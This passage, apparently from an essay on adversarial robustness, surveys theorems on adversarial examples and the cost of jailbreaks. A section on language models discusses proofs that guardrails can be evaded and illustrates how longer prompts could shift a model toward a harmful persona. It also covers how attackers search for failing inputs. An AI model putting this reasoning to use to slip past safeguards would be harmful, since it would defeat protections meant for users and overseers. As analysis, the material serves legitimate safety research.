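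The ease-of-discovery score comes closest to measuring whether a gap is closed to attackers with a given budget. A jailbreak gets 0 if finding it takes special access or a lot of computation, and 3 if anyone can look it up. But four levels are too few to track most changes in cost, and the scale doesn't tie any of them to a sum of money.

The first score depends on what else is available at the time. If an attacker spends $14,000 to jailbreak a well-protected model, but another model that costs $58 to break gives equally good help, the expensive jailbreak scores 0 for added capability. A developer that makes its own model much harder to break may therefore do little to stop a determined attacker until the other capable models are harder to break too. The Forum is taking comments on the draft until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then.

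## Would any learner have such gaps? Theorems and the human comparison

Companies rate jailbreaks by severity because they expect some to succeed whatever they do. Several theorems seem to support that expectation, though their assumptions often fit real systems poorly. Most of these theorems apply to every possible learner, unlike the law of robustness, which concerns a network's size. Comparing machines with people is a different kind of test. If a person easily handles a case that a machine gets wrong, a better learner is possible, at least for that case.

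### Errors are never far away in many dimensions

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with two concentric spheres and proves that if a classifier makes even a few errors on the inner sphere, most points on that sphere are close to an error.

A point on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions has n coordinates whose squares add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 1/√n. In 500 dimensions that is 0.045. If we call one direction "up", nearly the whole surface therefore lies in a thin band around the equator. Now suppose a classifier gets 1% of the surface wrong, and all its errors are in a cap around the north pole, as far as possible from everything else. Only 1% of points are more than 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, so the cap must start at a height of about 2.33 × 0.045,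 or 0.10. A typical point near the equator is then only about 0.10 from an error. Any other arrangement of the errors brings them closer on average, which gives

$$d(E)\ \lesssim\ \frac{\Phi^{-1}\big(1-\mu(E)\big)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

E is the set of errors, μ(E) is the share of the sphere it covers, and d(E) is the average distance to the nearest error. As in randomized smoothing, Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Doubling the average distance, from 0.10 to 0.21, requires cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to less than 2 in a million.

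Real networks behaved much as the theorem predicts. One network made no errors on 20 million random points, yet a search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from ordinary points on the inner sphere. For comparison, among 10,000 random points, the closest two were 1.25 apart.

The theorem does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors, and such classifiers exist for this task. When Gilmer and colleagues trained a suitably designed network on 50 million points, it learned a perfect boundary. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that makes almost no errors on the spheres, even under attack, after training on a modest amount of data.

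Real images also leave more room for improvement. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed an imaginary set of errors that covers 1% of images but is at an average distance of 6.59 from an image. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3. So a network could in principle be about five times as robust without being more accurate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that this geometry probably doesn't explain real adversarial examples by itself.

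Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result that applies even to classifiers without errors. They treat an image with n brightness values as a point in a cube whose sides have length 1. Let U_c be the highest density of class c anywhere in the cube, where a class spread evenly over the whole cube has a density of 1. If the classifier assigns no more than half the cube to class c, then a random image from that class is either misclassified or within a distance ε of a point with a different label, with probability at least

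$$1-U_c\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

For a class spread evenly over the cube, a change of length 1 is enough for 99.97% of images. That is small compared with the cube's diagonal, which is about 55 for CIFAR10 images, since they have 3,072 values.

But real images are far from evenly spread. Suppose a class used only half the brightness range for each value and was spread evenly over that smaller cube. U_c would then be 2^3,072, and the formula would give a negative, and therefore uninformative, probability until ε reached about 18. The usual test for image classifiers allows a total change of only 1.74. Photographs are probably much more concentrated than this, because neighbouring pixels tend to match.

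Shafahi and colleagues point out that higher resolution doesn't by itself make robust classification harder. If we replace every pixel with a block of identical pixels, the image has more dimensions, but the best possible classifier is exactly as robust relative to the image's size. They suspect that the complexity of the images matters more. They call the question in their title "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data and on what the attacker may do.

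Their definition also counts as a failure any nearby point that the classifier labels differently, even if the new label is correct. Where two classes touch, even a perfect classifier has to change its answer, so it fails by this definition. Part of the theorem's result is therefore that evenly spread classes are close together, which is not the learner's fault.

### Robustness can take more examples

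Even when a robust classifier exists, a learner may have too little data to find it. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for two classes whose inputs are normally distributed around opposite means, θ and −θ.

Suppose each input has 10,000 coordinates, each with an average of +1 or −1 depending on the class, and noise with a standard deviation of 5. The noise hides the class in any single coordinate, but a learner can combine them all. Suppose it sees one labelled example and uses that example's coordinates as weights. By direct calculation, the weighted sum for a new input from the same class averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so its sign is right more than 99.9% of the time.

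An opponent now shifts every coordinate by 0.25 against the weights. That shift is a twentieth of the noise. But the weights are mostly noise and have an average size of about 4.1, so the score falls by 10,000 × 0.25 × 4.1, or about 10,200, and the classifier is wrong more often than right. With the true averages as weights, the same attack would lower the score by only 2,500, and the classifier would still almost always be right. The learner needs more examples to average out the noise in its weights.

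Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can avoid this. When the noise is such that one example is enough for good ordinary accuracy, the number n needed for robustness satisfies

$$\frac{c}{\log d}\ \leq\ \frac{n}{\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}}\ \leq\ c'$$

Here d is the number of coordinates, ε is the largest change allowed in each, and c and c′ are constants. With 100 times as many coordinates, a learner needs roughly ten times as many examples.

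Real training shows some sign of this. A network trained on CIFAR10 learned to resist attacks on nearly all its training images, but classified only 47% of new images correctly under attack. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise concludes that the difficulty is learning robust classifiers that also work on new data, and that the amount of training data is very important.

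However, the number of extra examples needed for robustness depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose coordinates are all either +1 or −1. A classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer value removes any small change, so it needs no more examples for robustness than for ordinary accuracy. Images of handwritten digits are almost entirely black or white, which may be why networks resist attacks on them fairly well.

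Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, showed that the extra examples don't need labels. Their method trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled data, uses it to guess labels for a larger unlabelled collection, and trains a robust classifier on both. They proved that in the bell-curve model, the method achieves high robustness with only as many labels as ordinary learning needs. The total number of inputs still has to be as large as before, up to a constant factor.

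On CIFAR10, this method used 500,000 extra unlabelled images and reached 62.5% accuracy under attack, compared with 57.4% for the best earlier method in the comparison. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, replacing the guessed labels with the true ones added at most one percentage point to accuracy.

This helps where unlabelled inputs are easy to collect, but it helps less with rare-case gaps, where the inputs are missing. KataGo's self-play games lacked large rings, although every game had a winner and so came with a label. Irrelevant data also makes the method much less efficient. In the bell-curve model, if only a tenth of the unlabelled inputs are relevant, the learner needs ten times as many relevant ones, and so 100 times as many inputs in total.

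### Accuracy against robustness

More data doesn't help if the most accurate classifier is fragile. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task where this is the case in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Each input has one strong clue, which equals the label y (+1 or −1) 95% of the time and −y otherwise. It also has d weak clues, each equal to ηy plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak clue barely helps predict the label, but the sign of their average matches it more than 99% of the time.

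An opponent who can shift every clue by 0.06 can make the weak clues point to the wrong class while barely changing the strong one. A classifier that relied on the strong clue alone would be right 95% of the time with or without the attack. A more accurate classifier has to follow the weak clues when they conflict with the strong one, and the opponent exploits this.

Suppose a classifier is 99% accurate. The strong clue is misleading in 5% of cases, and the classifier can get at most 1% of all cases wrong, so it must side with the weak clues in at least four-fifths of those 5%. When the opponent takes an input with a correct strong clue and reverses its weak clues, the result looks just like one of those cases from the other class. The classifier therefore gets it wrong at least four times out of five, and its accuracy under attack is at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%. In general, if p is the reliability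 of the strong clue and the classifier's ordinary error rate is at most δ,

$$\text{accuracy under attack}\ \leq\ \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

This holds even with unlimited data, but it depends on the opponent being able to make an input from one class look like an input from the other. No classifier can label both correctly when they look the same.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that in four real image collections, images from different classes differ by much more than the changes researchers usually allow. If images from different classes are always more than 2r apart, a classifier that gives every input the label of the nearest real image is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to changes smaller than r. Such a change leaves an image closer to its original than to any image from another class. This classifier would need a list of every image that could occur,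 so the argument establishes only that an ideal classifier exists.

The separation was also measured on unaltered images. In a small human study by Bartoldson and colleagues, people sometimes no longer recognized an attacked image as its original class, so the right answer isn't always as clear as the measured distances suggest.

In practice, part of the trade-off seems to come from a shortage of data. With the extra images, Carmon and colleagues' network was also more accurate on unaltered images, scoring 89.7% against 87.1% for the best earlier method. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) found that combining robust training with unlabelled data could improve both ordinary and worst-case performance. But some of the trade-off remained. Ordinary training on the same extra images reached 96.4% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% under attack.

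### Robust classifiers that are too hard to learn

A learner with enough data might still need an impractical amount of computation. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018), Sébastien Bubeck, Eric Price and Ilya Razenshteyn constructed a task that has a robust classifier, but showed that a broad class of efficient algorithms, those that learn from averages over the data instead of individual examples, can't learn it. In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (2018), Bubeck, Lee and colleagues constructed a task with a classifier that withstands changes about as large as the inputs, and showed that no efficient algorithm can learn it if a standard assumption in cryptography is true.

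The idea is to hide the answer with cryptography. A pseudo-random generator expands a short secret key into a long string that no feasible program can tell from a truly random one. Anyone who knows the key can classify such strings easily. A learner without it could try every key, but a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^38 possible values.

A task like this can still look easy to a developer who measures only ordinary accuracy. If each input included an extra number, slightly above zero for one class and slightly below for the other, ordinary training would find this clue and get every answer right. But an opponent could reverse the clue with a tiny change, and the code would then be the only reliable clue left. The extra number resembles the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues describe.

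The theorem rules out a general guarantee that every robust classifier is feasible to learn, but we can infer little from it about particular tasks. Nobody has shown that tasks such as recognising animals or playing Go contain a hidden code. Cryptographers design codes to be hard to break, while people learn to recognise animals without apparent difficulty.

### Language models and finite guardrails

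Two proofs concern language models directly. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, 2023) proves, within its framework, that any behaviour training has made unlikely but not impossible can be triggered by some prompt, and that the probability of triggering it rises with the length of the prompt.

A simplified calculation shows why making a behaviour rarer may help so little. Suppose a model acts as a mixture of a good persona and a bad one, and the bad one starts with a probability of one in a million. The model treats the prompt as evidence about which persona to adopt, and each sentence of a suitable prompt doubles the odds of the bad one. After 20 sentences the odds are about even, and after 30 they are about 1,000 to 1. If training made the bad persona a million times rarer, the prompt would need only 20 more sentences to reach the same odds.

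Language models give every possible next word at least some probability, so hardly any behaviour has a probability of exactly zero. The assumption that the model responds steadily to evidence is weaker, because training can change how a model responds to a bad start. Qi and colleagues, for example, taught Llama to recover from harmful openings. This simple account also leaves out any separate classifier that blocks harmful answers.

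Vassilev makes a broader claim, that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will get past them. The proof, which Vassilev published in the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It begins with the set of prompts that a policy forbids, which is infinite because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless text.

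For a given prompt x and whole number n, Vassilev considers the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n". Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts. A program could go through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until a checker confirms the statement for some x, and then output that x. Such a program can be short, because n appears in it only once, and writing a number as large as a million takes only about 20 bits. For a large enough n, the program is shorter than n, so if it ever output x, it would disprove the statement the checker had just confirmed. The checker can therefore never confirm the statement for such an n, even for the infinitely many prompts for which it is true.

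This is a sound argument about what a checker can prove, but the unprovable statement is about the length of programs that output a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful. A guardrail can block a prompt without knowing the length of the shortest such program, so it doesn't follow that every policy can be evaded by some prompt. For example, a filter that refuses everything is a finite set of rules, and no prompt gets past it. That filter is useless, but a valid proof that every useful filter can be evaded would have to use the assumption that the filter is useful, and Vassilev's proof doesn't.

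Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. In one of its two cases, the statement about program length is false for every forbidden prompt. The proof counts the checker's failure to confirm that statement as satisfying the theorem, even though a correct checker should not confirm a false statement.

Vassilev's informal argument is more convincing. Language is so ambiguous that people can express the same intention in practically unlimited ways, and a fixed list of rules is unlikely to cover them all. The recommendation to keep searching for weaknesses and updating the guardrails is also sensible, but the record of broken defences supports it better than the theorem does.

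### From existence to discovery

A valid proof that failing inputs exist doesn't mean that an attacker can find them. Shafahi and colleagues list the difficulty of finding such inputs as one reason a system could be safe in practice despite their theorem. NIST likewise stresses that Vassilev's proof gives attackers no method for finding them.

The difficulty of the search depends largely on how much feedback the attacker gets. Suppose exactly one sequence of 20 tokens breaks a model, from a vocabulary of 50,000. An attacker who learns only whether the whole sequence works faces about 10^94 possibilities. An attacker who could learn whether each token was right would find them one at a time, in at most one million tries (20 × 50,000). Real attacks are somewhere in between. An attacker who can read an image classifier's weights can calculate which way to change every pixel, but one facing a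 chatbot that answers every attempt with the same refusal learns very little.

In the spheres experiment, a search guided by the network's loss easily found errors, reaching them from ordinary starting points in at most 1,000 steps. The same search found none when the spheres had fewer than 100 dimensions, although those networks may still have had some.

Some of the theorems do include an attack. In the task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, an opponent only has to shift the weak clues towards the wrong class, which requires knowing the task but nothing about the classifier. Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound also uses one fixed change for each class, which works against any classifier trained on too little data. But these results depend more than the others on simple, artificial data. The theorems about cubes and prompts are broader, but they don't provide an attack, so the attacker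 has to search for one.

### How people compare

The ring weakness in Go is the clearest case in which people do better. Amateurs can learn to see that a surrounded ring is in danger without thousands of examples. In a comment under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's creator David Wu wrote that a notable case comes up in top professional play only once every few years, and is usually news when it does. People seem to manage because they understand liberties and capture as general ideas and can stop to count. The essay describes its author's earlier certainty that Go programs would learn these ideas robustly, since the game has so few of them.

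So a learner can avoid this particular gap with little experience of it. But we don't know whether people have fewer gaps overall, because nobody has trained an adversary against a person as Wang and colleagues did against KataGo. One commenter under the essay imagined training an opponent by querying a perfect simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times. Such an opponent might well find positions that Carlsen consistently misjudges.

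A person is a much harder target to study. Someone who judged one picture every five seconds for eight hours a day would take about 174 days to judge a million. An attacker also can't read the weights in a person's brain, and would have to find out by trial alone how to change each of the 3,072 values in a small colour picture. That would take about 3,000 judgements, or half a working day, for a single step of the attack. By then the person would be tired and might have noticed the attack. A person who loses a game of Go to a strange trick can also remember it next time, whereas the KataGo network stayed the same while it was under attack.

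Experimenters have therefore tested people with attacks designed against machines. In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues altered photographs to fool several image classifiers at once, then showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second. The alterations made people more likely to choose the wrong label. In 2023, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people pairs of slightly altered photographs with no time limit. When asked which picture looked more like a cat, for example, people chose the one altered to make a classifier label it a cat more often than chance.

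These effects are much weaker than the near-total failure of an ordinary classifier under attack. They shift people's choices, and in the 2018 experiment people had almost no time to look. But attacks designed against one network are often much weaker against another, and a brain presumably differs from a classifier more than two classifiers differ from each other. The experiments show that human vision is at least somewhat vulnerable, but not how vulnerable it would be to an attack designed for it.

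People's greater robustness may also have little to do with how they learn. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that people sometimes score below machines on standard tests because people ignore fragile features that machines use. If so, people are robust partly because they give up some accuracy, a trade-off that developers could also choose. People compare less well on safeguards, since confidence tricks have long worked on one person after another.

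### Which sense of "fundamental" survives

Nobody has proved the strongest claim, that every learner must have such gaps. It is true for tasks in which an allowed change to the input can make two classes indistinguishable, but then there is no right answer to learn. In other cases, a learner could avoid the gaps with more data, more computation or a better starting assumption. People avoid some gaps that machines have, but nobody has searched properly for any gaps in people, so the human comparison doesn't settle the question.

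These theorems don't support the claim that deep learning itself is at fault either. Most of them apply to any method of learning, so they can't show that neural networks are worse than the alternatives. But amateurs understand rings easily, which suggests that current networks lack something. The cause could be a limit of neural networks or the way developers train them.

Two results directly support the claim that the current training objective is at fault. In the task with one strong clue and many weak ones, Tsipras and colleagues compared two objectives for the same simple kind of classifier, with unlimited data. Minimising the ordinary loss produced a classifier that was more than 99% accurate on unaltered inputs but less than 1% accurate under attack. Minimising the adversarial loss produced one that was 95% accurate in both cases. Gilmer and colleagues found something similar in practice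 when they started a network at a perfect solution to the spheres task and continued ordinary training. The average loss kept falling, but the worst-case loss rose quickly, and after 1,000 steps a search could find errors.
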